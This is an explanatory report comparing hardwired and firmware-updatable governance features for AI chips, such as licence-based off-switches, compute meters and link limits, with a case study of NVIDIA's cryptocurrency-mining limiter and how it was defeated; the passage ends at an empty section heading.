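# Hardwired versus firmware-updatable governance features in AI chips

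## What can be changed in a chip after it is made

A governance feature is a function in a chip that enforces a rule about the chip's use or produces evidence of how it was used. Researchers and policy analysts have proposed such features for AI chips, the processors that data centres use to train and run large AI models. They focus on chips because, unlike data or algorithms, chips are physical goods that nobody can copy, and because a few companies design and make nearly all the advanced ones. The designer of a governance feature must choose whether to hardwire each part or implement it in firmware. A hardwired part is fixed in the chip's circuits or read-only memory during manufacture, and no later update can change it. Firmware is low-level code that runs on small processors inside a device, and the manufacturer can usually replace it after sale. Hardwiring protects a part from later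 tampering but also makes its mistakes permanent. Firmware allows repairs and new rules, but attackers can also target the update route, and everyone who relies on the feature must trust whoever signs the updates.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the three features used as examples here. A licence check makes a chip slow down or stop after a set amount of computation until its operator loads a new licence, a short file from a regulator or other issuer. A compute meter counts the chip's activity, such as its clock cycles, and cryptographically signs the count so that an outsider can compare it with what a developer reports about a training run. A link limit restricts how many chips can exchange data at high speed, since training the largest models takes many chips with such connections. The limit can be either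 a "fixed set", whose chips connect at full speed only to one another, or an adjustable cap, which an authorised party can raise or lower later.

### From gates to drivers

A firmware update cannot change the logic gates of a finished chip. A company that wants different circuits has to design a new version, manufacture it and wait for buyers to retire the old one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that it would take one to four years to add a change to all leading AI chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation stops being useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The design time is a loose guess, because NVIDIA does not publish its schedules. The replacement time assumes that the stock of AI chips keeps growing at its recent pace, and slower growth would lengthen it.

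Code in mask ROM is as permanent as the chip's circuits. The masks that print the chip's metal layers also set the contents of this memory, so every chip in a batch carries the same code. Open Se Cura, an open-source chip project, describes the code as "baked" into the masks. The manufacturer can correct the code for the next batch, but this requires new masks and new testing, and chips already sold keep the old version. Designers therefore put very little code in mask ROM. In OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, part of the documentation of an open-source security chip, the ROM code does some minimal setup, checks the next piece of code and runs it. Despite its name, this "ROM extension" is stored in rewritable flash memory, and the company that created the chip can replace it after sale.

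Fuses are bits that can be set once after manufacture and never reset. (In an antifuse, a high voltage makes a permanent connection.) Unlike mask ROM, they can differ from chip to chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open-source security block for data-centre chips, assigns some fuses to the factory and others to the field. The factory sets a secret seed unique to each device and a value that identifies the manufacturer's keys. After sale, authorised parties can burn fuses that revoke a key or raise the minimum permitted firmware version. Burning a fuse takes little effort, but each chip has a limited number, and Caliptra has only four bits for revoking one type of manufacturer key. The specification also requires chip makers to control who may burn fuses in the field, since an attacker who could do so could put the device out of service.

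Some designs allow small changes to code that is otherwise permanent. A patchable ROM holds a short list of addresses, and when the processor reaches one of them, it runs replacement instructions instead of the originals. Microcode is internal code that tells a processor how to carry out some of its instructions. Manufacturers can patch part of it, and the processor reloads the patch each time it starts. In both cases, normally only the manufacturer can issue a patch, space for patches is limited, and a patch can change only behaviour that the designers chose to control with patchable code.

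The manufacturer can issue a new version of signed firmware at any time. It pays for writing, testing and distributing the update. Installing it takes operators effort and sometimes causes downtime, although Caliptra can replace its own running firmware without restarting the machine. Outsiders depend on the company that holds the signing key for any change to the firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that this company may not be the AI chip's designer, because other companies make components such as the network controller beside the chip, and each component has its own firmware.

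Drivers and other software on the host computer are the easiest to change. Whoever administers the machine can do so at any time, which limits their use for enforcement. Hardware can help with verification by signing a record of which software an operator loaded, but this does not stop the operator from running something else later.

### How a chip checks its firmware

Secure boot is a start-up check that lets a device run only firmware with a valid signature. It relies on hash functions and public-key signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. Changing a single character of the file gives an unrelated value, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A public-key signature uses a pair of linked keys, one private and one public. The signer computes a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *H*(file)), where *H*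 is the hash function. The chip needs only the public key to compute Verify(public key, *H*(file), *s*), which returns yes or no. A yes means that the file is unaltered and that someone with the private key signed it.

The ROM specification in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* documentation shows how these tools fit together when a chip starts up:

1. Power arrives, and a small processor begins to run the code in ROM. The values of the fuses become available to it.
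2. The firmware arrives as a bundle of public keys, signatures, a header, a table of contents and the program files. Nothing in the bundle counts as genuine yet.
3. The ROM code hashes the bundle's list of manufacturer keys and compares the result with a 384-bit hash in the fuses. If they differ, the start-up fails. Storing one hash takes far fewer fuses than storing every key.
4. The ROM code consults the revocation fuses to see whether the key in use is still valid.
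5. It verifies the signatures on the header, both the manufacturer's and that of the chip's owner.
6. The header contains a hash of the table of contents, which in turn contains a hash of each program file. By comparing hashes down this chain, the ROM code extends the signature on one small header to the whole bundle.
7. It compares the firmware's security version number with the minimum in the fuses, and firmware below the minimum does not run.
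8. If everything matches, the processor jumps to the new firmware.

The version check in step 7 is needed because signatures do not expire. A release with a known flaw still carries a valid signature years after the flaw is repaired, so without the check an attacker could reinstall it. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only increase. Once the repaired version is out, the manufacturer burns more fuses to raise the counter, and the old version no longer starts. This protection is optional in Caliptra, which includes a fuse that switches it off for systems where another component guards against old versions. On AI chips, for example, NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that operators who use the company's Secure AI mode with version 1.8.0 or later of the firmware for its Hopper systems have no supported way to return to 1.7.1 or earlier.

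Nothing checks the ROM code, the fuses or the circuits that compute the hashes. They form the root of trust, the part of a device that must work correctly for every later security check to be reliable. Current AI chips already have one. For example, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips contain a dedicated security processor that starts from unchangeable ROM and must establish the chain of checks before any other firmware may run. A device can also use the same hashes for attestation, in which it signs a statement of its identity and the firmware it has loaded.

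### "Hardware-enabled" does not mean hardwired

Most of the governance features that policy papers call "hardware-enabled" or "on-chip" would keep their rules in firmware or other software, not in the silicon. O'Gara and colleagues state that their mechanisms may need no new hardware, only changes to firmware or drivers that use existing functions such as secure boot. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, envisages new export rules reaching chips through "a simple software update, backed by secure hardware". Its central component is a security module that blocks the chip unless the firmware and any operating licence the rules require are valid and current. For the short term, the report suggests delivering an early version of the licence to exported chips as a firmware update. FlexHEG, the design that Petrie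 and Aarne describe, likewise puts updatable rules on a protected processor.

Compute meters show how widely the builds can differ under a single name. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three architectures:

- One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each uses fewer than 40,000 transistors, verifies licences in its own circuitry with public keys from mask ROM, and counts down a usage allowance. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an NVIDIA H100, which has 80 billion transistors.
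- Another puts the metering in a single guarantee processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure.
- The cheapest reuses performance counters that the H100 already has. Its makers intended them for debugging, and firmware interfaces can reach them, which is why Ansari considers this option the weakest against a determined opponent.

Only the small blocks come close to a hardwired feature. Ansari rates on-chip metering as a whole as still requiring research and development.

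### Unchangeable, correct and impossible to bypass

A feature can have any one of three properties without the others: nobody can change it, it does what its designers intended, and nobody can get around it. Arguments for hardwiring often conflate these properties.

Code that cannot be changed after manufacture can still contain flaws. NCC Group (2023), a security firm, spent 30 person-days examining Caliptra, including the code destined for its mask ROM, and reported vulnerabilities. The developers fixed them, and a retest found one more, which they also fixed. Such reviews are most useful before manufacture, because a correction to ROM code reaches only the chips made after it. The same flaw in updatable firmware would be easier to fix, though an update can also introduce a flaw into firmware that was correct.

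A permanent feature can still be bypassed. Someone with physical access may be able to disturb a chip's power supply so that a sound signature check gives the wrong result, an attack known as fault injection. Petrie and Aarne note that chips without specific protection are vulnerable to it, and that common defences include repeating an important check and comparing the results. Caliptra's designers include fault injection among the threats they plan for but exclude attacks that open the chip's package. More broadly, according to CNAS, makers of commercial security features did not usually design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. This matters more for governance features than for ordinary computer security, because the person with physical access is the chip's owner, whom the rule is supposed to bind.

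A bypass can also leave the feature unchanged. For example, a limit on the fast connections between chips may work exactly as specified while data takes a slower path through the host computer. Conversely, a meter that no computation can avoid may still count some operations wrongly.

### The three examples, part by part

The table sorts the opening examples based on the designs that O'Gara and colleagues describe. A builder could put several entries in a different category, especially the logic that compares a count with a limit, which works in either circuits or firmware.

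| Feature | Parts that stay fixed | Parts that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Licence check | The issuer's public key, the chip's identity number, the counting circuits | The licences and the amount of computation each one allows; the firmware that reads them; the number of the last licence used, which only rises |
| Compute meter | The counters in the circuits, the chip's private signing key | Which counts the firmware reads, how it combines them, what it reports |
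| Link limit, fixed set | The root of trust, the membership of the set | Little, unless the design allows for replacing broken chips |
| Link limit, adjustable cap | Each chip's cryptographic identity, any encryption circuits on the links | The cap itself, with authorisation from a party such as a regulator |

The fixed set is the most rigid of these. Chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators have to replace them, and a set that cannot accept new chips shrinks with each failure. O'Gara and colleagues list a secure way to replace members as an open research question. They also ask whether anyone can build a way to change the adjustable cap remotely without making the cap easy for a moderately resourced owner to bypass.

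## The same licence check built in firmware and in silicon

James Petrie, a co-author of the FlexHEG report, has designed two versions of the licence check, both of which stop a chip if its operator has no current licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a firmware update for AI chips that companies already make and sell. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a small circuit that would be built into future chips, with thousands of copies on each chip.

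Policy papers call this mechanism offline licensing. CNAS and RAND, an American research organisation, each proposed a version in January 2024. O'Gara and colleagues divide it into the licence itself, a meter that counts computation, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip. A regulator that learns of a stolen chip can stop it without sending it a command, by issuing no more licences for it. The chip halts when its last licence runs out. Petrie argues that an off-switch has to work this way because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

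Intel already sells something similar through its On Demand scheme, in which customers buy licences that unlock certain functions of a processor. For AI chips the idea is still a proposal, which is how Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) described the CNAS version. Ansari lists off-switches in silicon among the mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

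### The firmware design

A licence in the 2024 design is a small file that states how many clock cycles it allows, which chip it is for, and its own serial number. The regulator signs the file with its private key. The chip then works as follows:

1. The chip starts up through secure boot, which confirms that the manufacturer signed the firmware.
2. The firmware looks in the chip's permanent memory for a usable licence. The device number must match the chip, the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for example), and the regulator's signature must be valid.
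3. If there is no such licence, the chip reports an error and does no computation until it receives one.
4. If there is one, the firmware records its number as used and adds its clock cycles to the allowance.
5. The firmware subtracts cycles as the chip runs. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and returns to step 2.

The device number stops an owner from unlocking thousands of chips with one licence, and the licence number stops the owner from reusing that licence on the same chip.

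Petrie meters clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track time in use, which is simple to regulate. Chips probably have several clocks, so the firmware could compare their counts and treat a mismatch as a sign of tampering. His example licence allows 10^15 cycles. NVIDIA lists a top speed of 1,755 MHz for one version of the H100, and at that speed the licence would last 10^15 / (1.755 × 10^9) ≈ 570,000 seconds, or 6.6 days.

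The record of used licences is a weak point because it must be stored where the owner cannot rewrite it. Ordinary flash memory is usually easy to rewrite, and signing the record would not stop someone from restoring an older copy. Petrie would rather use spare fuses, but he guesses that a chip has only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence used up one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses could accept 100 licences, so each would have to last about 18 days to cover five years. A regulator that wanted to stop the chip might have to wait that long.

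The shortage of secure memory also affects owners who follow the rules. The chip cannot securely store a number that keeps falling, so owners lose the rest of the current licence when they switch the chip off. For chips without any secure memory, Petrie suggests having the chip generate a random number at start-up and the regulator sign a reply to it. The 2025 design is based on this idea.

### Why the firmware design depends on the manufacturer

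The regulator signs the licences, but the manufacturer controls the code that checks them. Secure boot accepts only firmware with the manufacturer's signature, so a regulator could not install the licence check on NVIDIA's chips without NVIDIA's help. The company opposes such features, and its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Petrie thinks chip companies might cooperate if governments let them sell licence-checking chips to customers whom export controls now exclude.

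The regulator's public key is part of the firmware file, and the manufacturer's signature protects it from alteration. If someone steals the regulator's private key, the manufacturer can release firmware with a new public key. But anyone able to sign firmware could also substitute their own key or remove the licence check. Petrie mentions the risks of someone stealing the manufacturer's signing key and of an employee inserting a backdoor. He also recommends that manufacturers not decide who gets a licence, since they have a commercial interest in the decision, but this separation holds only if the manufacturer doesn't sign firmware that bypasses the regulator.

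Rollback protection is essential for a similar reason. An old firmware release is normally dangerous only if it contains a flaw, but here any release from before the licence check can be used to bypass it, because the release has a valid signature and doesn't check for a licence. The manufacturer can raise the minimum firmware version on new chips before selling them. On chips already sold, the owner has to install the new firmware and raise the minimum.

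An owner who never installs the update keeps a chip that works without licences. Petrie suggests governments could require the update by law, or make it a condition of favourable treatment for future chip purchases. Manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Owners would use attestation to prove they had complied, although the chip's report might need an extra field to show the minimum firmware version.

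Current chips seem to have the necessary hardware. Petrie cites an NVIDIA brief that says the H100 has secure boot and rollback protection. He infers that it must have some memory that owners cannot easily rewrite, though he could not establish how much of it is free. The brief attributes these protections to the CEC, a separate security chip. *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, an NVIDIA notice about the previous generation of cards, describes versions offered without that chip during a shortage. These kept secure boot and rollback protection but lost firmware attestation and the ability to revoke keys. The main chip on those cards could therefore have enforced a licence check but could not have proved to a regulator that the check was installed. With the Hopper generation, NVIDIA added a root of trust and attested start-up to the main chip.

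### The hardwired design

The 2025 design puts the whole check into circuits that Petrie calls security blocks. Each block makes its own decision:

1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero, and the part of the chip that it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number that it uses only once.
3. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to the licence issuer.
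4. The issuer signs a licence for each nonce and sends the licences back.
5. The block checks the signature against a public key in mask ROM. If the licence is genuine and matches the nonce, the block increases its allowance by the amount in the licence.
6. The block subtracts one for every operation it permits. At zero, it stops the logic it controls until it receives another licence.

This "essential logic" does a small job that the rest of the chip depends on. One block might perform additions, and another might route data, sending a packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. If even a few of these jobs go undone, the chip's results are wrong. Someone without licences would therefore have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic inside them. This resistance to physical attack is Petrie's main reason for the design.

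The nonce replaces both the device number and the licence number, because it ties each licence to one block and a single use. The blocks therefore need no permanent record of used licences. They also run no firmware, so there is no older version to reinstall, and the check does not use the manufacturer's signature. Ordinary firmware can still carry the nonces and licences in and out of the chip. The check does not rely on anything outside the blocks, so a flaw in that firmware could interrupt delivery but could not produce a valid licence.

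In exchange, the hardwired design requires the operator to communicate with the issuer much more often. A chip with the firmware design can store several licences in advance and use them after a restart. In the hardwired design, a restart sets every allowance to zero and makes earlier licences useless, so a data centre that loses power cannot resume work until the issuer has answered a new set of nonces. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, which allow time to repair a broken connection but do not help after a power cut. Petrie also proposes satellite links or hand-carried storage as emergency routes.

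The issuer's workload also grows. Elsewhere in the paper, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which would require 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 per second. With the firmware design and licences lasting 6.6 days, a million chips would need fewer than two signatures per second.

Each round of nonces also sends data out of the data centre, about 16 kilobytes per chip for 1,000 blocks and 160 kilobytes for 10,000. Petrie puts this at roughly 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that operators may worry about leaks, especially if they keep their machines off the internet. The firmware design needs only a list of device numbers once and licence files afterwards.

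### Chip area and repeated nonces

The blocks would take up very little of the chip. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, for which Petrie cites a published design of fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate this makes 36,000 transistors, and he rounds the whole block up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on an H100:

40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million / 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5%

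This is a share of the transistors rather than the area, and the two can differ because memory packs transistors more densely than logic does, but even a share several times larger would be small. The design work is probably a greater burden, since engineers would have to fit thousands of blocks into the layout without slowing the chip. Petrie suggests placing them where the timing leaves room for extra delay.

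A footnote in the paper estimates how likely a new nonce is to match one for which the issuer has already signed a licence. It multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips, two licences per block per day, five years and 365 days per year, and gives the result as about 36 × 10^12 licences. The correct product is ten times smaller:

10^3 × 10^6 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10^12

The printed figure would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, the number used in the area calculation. A 128-bit nonce has 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so the chance of a match is about 10^-26 with the stated inputs and 10^-25 with 10,000 blocks. The error makes no practical difference, since both probabilities are negligible even for an attacker who has collected every licence ever issued.

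The estimate depends on the nonces being truly random. If a design fault left only 40 bits of real randomness, there would be about 1.1 trillion possible nonces, fewer than the licences already issued, and matches would be common. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness to guard against this. Such a fault might be repairable in firmware, but in a security block it would last as long as the chip.

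### Variety instead of repair

Since nobody can update the blocks, Petrie proposes building several types into each chip so that no single flaw defeats them all. One type would replace the random number with a block number and a counter in antifuses. The counter would need about 2,000 bits for daily licences over five years. Others would use different signature algorithms, in case one weakens over time. The simplest type would use no cryptography. The block would store 10,000 secret bits, the issuer would keep a copy, and a licence would have to contain 50 of the bits, chosen by the nonce.

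Using several types of block protects against flaws that let unlicensed use through, because the other types would still stop the chip. But if one type wrongly rejected genuine licences, its share of the essential logic would stop and the whole chip would fail, even if the other types worked correctly. Each added type increases the chance of this mistake. Petrie recognises that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use and expects the usual testing of chip components to keep the risk low. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could correct the same mistake with an update.

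Petrie puts the issuer's public key in mask ROM because someone could write the wrong key, by accident or on purpose, if the factory stored it in antifuses after manufacture. But if the issuer lost every copy of the matching private key, all chips with that public key would stop permanently, and a thief who obtained the private key could issue unlimited licences. His precautions include secure backups, a requirement for several parties to approve each licence, and different keys for different batches of chips, although each new key requires a new mask.

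### Stopping the chip or slowing it down

Both designs halt the chip completely. Under the milder RAND proposal, as Ansari describes it, an unlicensed chip would continue at 1% of its normal performance. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, criticise full shutdown because it also stops harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. They simulated an NVIDIA A100 with circuits that restrict its memory system by adjustable amounts. Cutting the capacity of the chip's shared cache to one eighth reduced performance by up to 80% while a language model was processing its prompt, but had almost no effect while it was generating text. Making the cache eight times slower to respond had roughly the reverse effect. The circuits would add fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage cells.

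Circuits like these are hardwired, but how much they slow a chip is adjustable. Either licence check could use them to slow an unlicensed chip, so a mistaken refusal would do less harm.

### How long each would take

Petrie estimated in 2024 that developers could build a firmware proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. In the best case, the update would reach both new and existing chips within a year. He considered the estimate rough because the chips' details are not public. He thought the task was probably simpler than NVIDIA's 2021 restriction on cryptocurrency mining, which had to distinguish mining from other work.

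Estimates for hardware are much longer. CNAS expected leading firms to need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security. Petrie and Aarne's total of 3.7 to 7.9 years starts when the manufacturer begins work and includes 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace old ones. If the manufacturer began in December 2026, the process would end between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

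These totals are not directly comparable with Petrie's one year, because the firmware estimate ends when the update is available and the hardware estimate ends when older chips no longer matter for frontier work. The first hardwired chips could appear after one to four years, while the firmware check would cover existing chips only as fast as their owners installed it.

The replacement time comes from data by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The total computing power of NVIDIA's chips grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year from 2019, and older generations tended to fall below half of the total about four years after their introduction. For example, the Ampere generation, introduced in 2020, made up 47% of the total in early 2024 and 21% by the end of that year.

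In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate and every new chip had the hardwired check, chips without it would make up 1/2.5^2.7 ≈ 8% of all computing power after 2.7 years and about 3% after 3.9 years. While the check was still being designed, the stock of chips without it would grow about 2.5-fold each year, or 39-fold over four years. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* already put worldwide capacity at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s.

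Both Petrie and CNAS therefore recommend starting with firmware and adding stronger hardware later. Petrie hoped in 2024 that the two stages could use identical licence files. His later design rules this out because its licences are issued in response to nonces instead of naming a chip and a serial number. Regulators could still use the same procedure to decide who gets a licence. The engineering for the firmware version should take only months, so more than two years after his estimate, the main obstacle seems to be persuading a manufacturer to sign the firmware and owners to install it.

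The table compares the two designs after the chips have left the factory.

| | Firmware design (2024) | Hardwired design (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What people can repair or change | Faults in the licence check, the regulator's public key, what the meter counts, how the chip responds without a licence | The size of each allowance, the issuer's procedures, the firmware that carries nonces and licences |
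| What nobody can repair | Faults in the boot ROM or in the circuits beneath the firmware, a shortage of spare fuses | Faults in the security blocks, the public key and signature algorithms, any route through the chip that the blocks fail to cover |
| Whom the chip's owner must trust | The manufacturer, with every new release; the regulator, to keep issuing licences | The designer and factory, to have built the blocks correctly; the issuer, to answer nonces and keep its keys safe for the life of the chip |
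| Whom the regulator must trust | The manufacturer, never to sign firmware that omits the check or to lose its signing key | The designer and factory, to have left no way around the blocks; everyone who holds an issuing key |

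## What fixing a feature protects against

The main argument for hardwiring a governance feature concerns the number of chips that an attacker can affect. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who want to evade a rule on a large scale prefer methods that spread cheaply to thousands of chips.
2. Replaceable code gives them such a method.
3. Fixed circuits force them to work on each chip separately.
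4. Fixing a feature therefore raises the cost of large-scale evasion.

### How many chips an attacker needs

Whether the first premise holds depends on what the attacker wants. Petrie and Aarne note that someone stealing secret data may need to compromise only one device, while someone evading a licence requirement may have to modify thousands or millions. Licence checks, compute meters and link limits restrict large-scale computing, so the premise fits them well. Petrie therefore aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. His main adversary is a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise.

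Spread over 10,000 chips, that budget comes to $100,000 per chip. Modifying each chip would have to be very expensive to use that up, so cost alone may not stop such a project. Petrie and Aarne also list each modification's success rate, the time it takes and the availability of equipment, and these may limit an attacker sooner than money does.

### When one attack works on every chip

A chip's owner can try both remote and physical attacks. A remote attack reaches the chip through a network or the software it runs. Once someone has developed one, they can reuse it on every chip of that model with almost no extra work. A physical attack requires tools and access to the chip, and the attacker usually has to repeat it on the next one.

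Secure boot blocks unsigned firmware, so an attacker needs the manufacturer's signing key, a flaw in the firmware or its update checks, or a release that the manufacturer signed by mistake. Any of these can produce an attack that is easy to copy, so the second premise is true only after such a failure. The manufacturer can often fix the fault, but an owner who benefits from it has no reason to install the fix.

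Fixed circuits contain no code to replace, but fault injection can still make them produce a wrong result. For example, a brief disturbance of the power supply can cause an error because transistors represent 0 and 1 as voltages and need time to switch. An attacker may also be able to edit the circuits with a focused ion beam machine, which can cut and add connections on a finished chip. Specialist laboratories have these machines, but Petrie notes that most common ones cannot resolve circuit features as small as those on the most advanced chips.

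His design also requires an attacker to defeat most of the thousands of security blocks on a chip. If each edit succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the chip, then *n* independent edits all succeed with probability *p*^*n*. For 1,000 edits:

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000

A chip with a single hardwired check gets no such benefit, because *n* is 1. Much of the protection therefore comes from having many separate checks, not only from fixing them in silicon.

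The calculation assumes that attackers must defeat the blocks one at a time, which is not true if the design has a logical flaw. Every chip made from that design has the same flaw, and owners may be able to exploit it with ordinary software. If the designers left one route through the chip without a check, for example, programmers could rewrite their workload to use only that route and then share the program. Petrie's defence against this is to audit the chip's layout for such gaps, but if the audit misses one, no update can close it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that insecure AI chips may need replacing.

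If chips share a secret, one successful attack can also compromise all of them. Petrie and Aarne consider an enclosure that loses the key to the chip's encrypted firmware if someone tampers with it. An attacker who obtained one usable copy of the firmware, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could then unlock all of their chips. Petrie's main design avoids this problem because its blocks store only a public key, which doesn't need to be secret.

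A backdoor inserted during design or manufacture also spreads to a whole production run. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from governments than editing individual chips. Petrie proposes taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest making AI chips in many different designs, so that an attack on one design affects only a fraction of chips. One method they propose is to build important parts from reconfigurable logic, whose connections engineers can change after manufacture. This gives up some of the permanence that hardwiring is supposed to provide.

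Hardwiring a feature stops attackers from changing it through signed updates. But it forces them to attack each chip separately only if the circuits have no exploitable logical flaw, the chips share no secret that would help an attacker, and the factory built the intended design.

### Hidden and open adversaries

Ansari divides adversaries into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid licensing costs or reporting rules would mostly exploit weak firmware or faulty licence checks. He thinks signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can in principle counter these attacks. Well-funded non-state groups could also attack selected chips physically. Governments with specialist laboratories could edit circuits or reverse-engineer a whole chip, but he considers it economically implausible even for them to alter thousands of chips one by one.

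On this account, hardwiring is most useful against the second and third tiers, but Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for protection against physical attack. He mentions attackers measuring a circuit's power use or emissions to learn its secrets, and attackers disturbing its voltage. Measurement matters little for Petrie's main design, which holds no secrets, though it would matter for the variants that store secret keys. Disturbing the voltage is a threat to all of these designs.

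Petrie and Aarne also separate covert adversaries, who break a rule only if they expect to escape detection, from overt ones, who break it openly. A company evading domestic rules would be covert. It would probably involve only a few trusted employees, because anyone who knew about the evasion might report it. However, dozens of employees took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

Hardwiring helps against covert adversaries because physical tampering can leave traces, while a software bypass might leave no physical trace. Random inspections can make large-scale tampering much harder to hide than a small experiment. If an owner has altered a fraction *f* of its chips, and inspectors examine *n* chips at random and always recognise an altered one, their chance of finding at least one is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a check of 50 would expose the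 owner with a probability of 99.5% if it had altered 10,000 chips, but only about 5% if it had altered 100.

For this reason, Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence, meaning that an attack leaves signs inspectors can find later. CNAS thinks tamper evidence could be enough where occasional inspections are possible.

Evidence of tampering does not stop an overt adversary, such as a government that abandons a treaty. Petrie and Aarne think such a government could assign thousands of experts to find a flaw and then exploit it across all its chips. They therefore want the enclosure to permanently disable a chip when it detects tampering.

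### NVIDIA's mining limiter

In 2021 people were buying gaming graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that at the time paid users for performing large numbers of hash computations. NVIDIA announced that drivers for its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and reduce its speed by about half (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). Many of the cards' owners wanted to remove this restriction.

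NVIDIA said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS (its start-up firmware) prevented users from removing the limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* still described the limiter as software. Both descriptions seem accurate, because the driver recognised mining and signature checks blocked drivers that NVIDIA had not signed.

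Less than three weeks after the card went on sale, NVIDIA itself released a driver that removed the limit in some configurations. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explained that the cards accepted it because it was a genuine NVIDIA driver. NVIDIA withdrew the download, but people already had copies, which did not expire. Some other checks still worked, including one on the width of the card's connection to the computer. The driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux.

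NVIDIA then made new RTX 3060 cards require a later driver. In *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, Smith (2021) guessed that the company had blown one or more fuses so that the new cards would reject older BIOS versions and the BIOS could then require the newer driver. NVIDIA did not confirm this. It also put the limiter on three more models, using a revised BIOS that set a minimum driver version (Smith, *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, 2021).

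The revised limiter lasted longer. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports that NiceHash, a mining software company, defeated it in two steps and that an outside team confirmed the second. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) dates the announcement of the full unlock to the first weekend of May 2022. NiceHash soon overcame most of a third version as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

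| Version of the limiter | On sale from | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| First, on the RTX 3060 | 25 February 2021 | NVIDIA's own driver removed it in some configurations by mid-March 2021 |
| Second, on most cards in the series | Mid to late May 2021 | NiceHash's software reached 70% of full mining speed in August 2021 and 100% in May 2022 |
| Third, on the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080 | 2022 | NiceHash's software reached 90% soon after early May 2022 |

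The driver that NVIDIA released by mistake supports the second premise. A single signed file removed the limit for anyone with a suitable card, and NVIDIA could not recall it. The file could not have removed a limiter built entirely into fixed circuits.

Hardwiring NVIDIA's mining limiter probably would not have stopped NiceHash. NiceHash's program for the third version of the limiter required a recent NVIDIA driver, which suggests that it evaded detection without replacing the driver. A hardwired detector that looked for the same patterns would have had the same weakness, and one successful program would still have worked on every card.

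Being able to change the limiter was of limited help to NVIDIA. Wuebbling stated in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the extension to other models did not apply to cards already sold, and the new driver requirement for the RTX 3060 also covered only later shipments. But NVIDIA was shipping corrected cards to shops about two months after its mistake, much sooner than it could have redesigned the chip.

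NVIDIA could also withdraw the restriction, and did so with a new driver after Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* measured an increase from 75 to more than 103 million hashes per second on one card when mining a related cryptocurrency. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022), the release notes did not mention the change. A regulator relying on a manufacturer's firmware would want to know about such a release before owners installed it.

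A licence check would be harder to evade by NiceHash's method, because it does not have to recognise a particular kind of work. But the rewards for defeating it could also be larger. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned a miner about $5 a day.

### Switching a feature off for good

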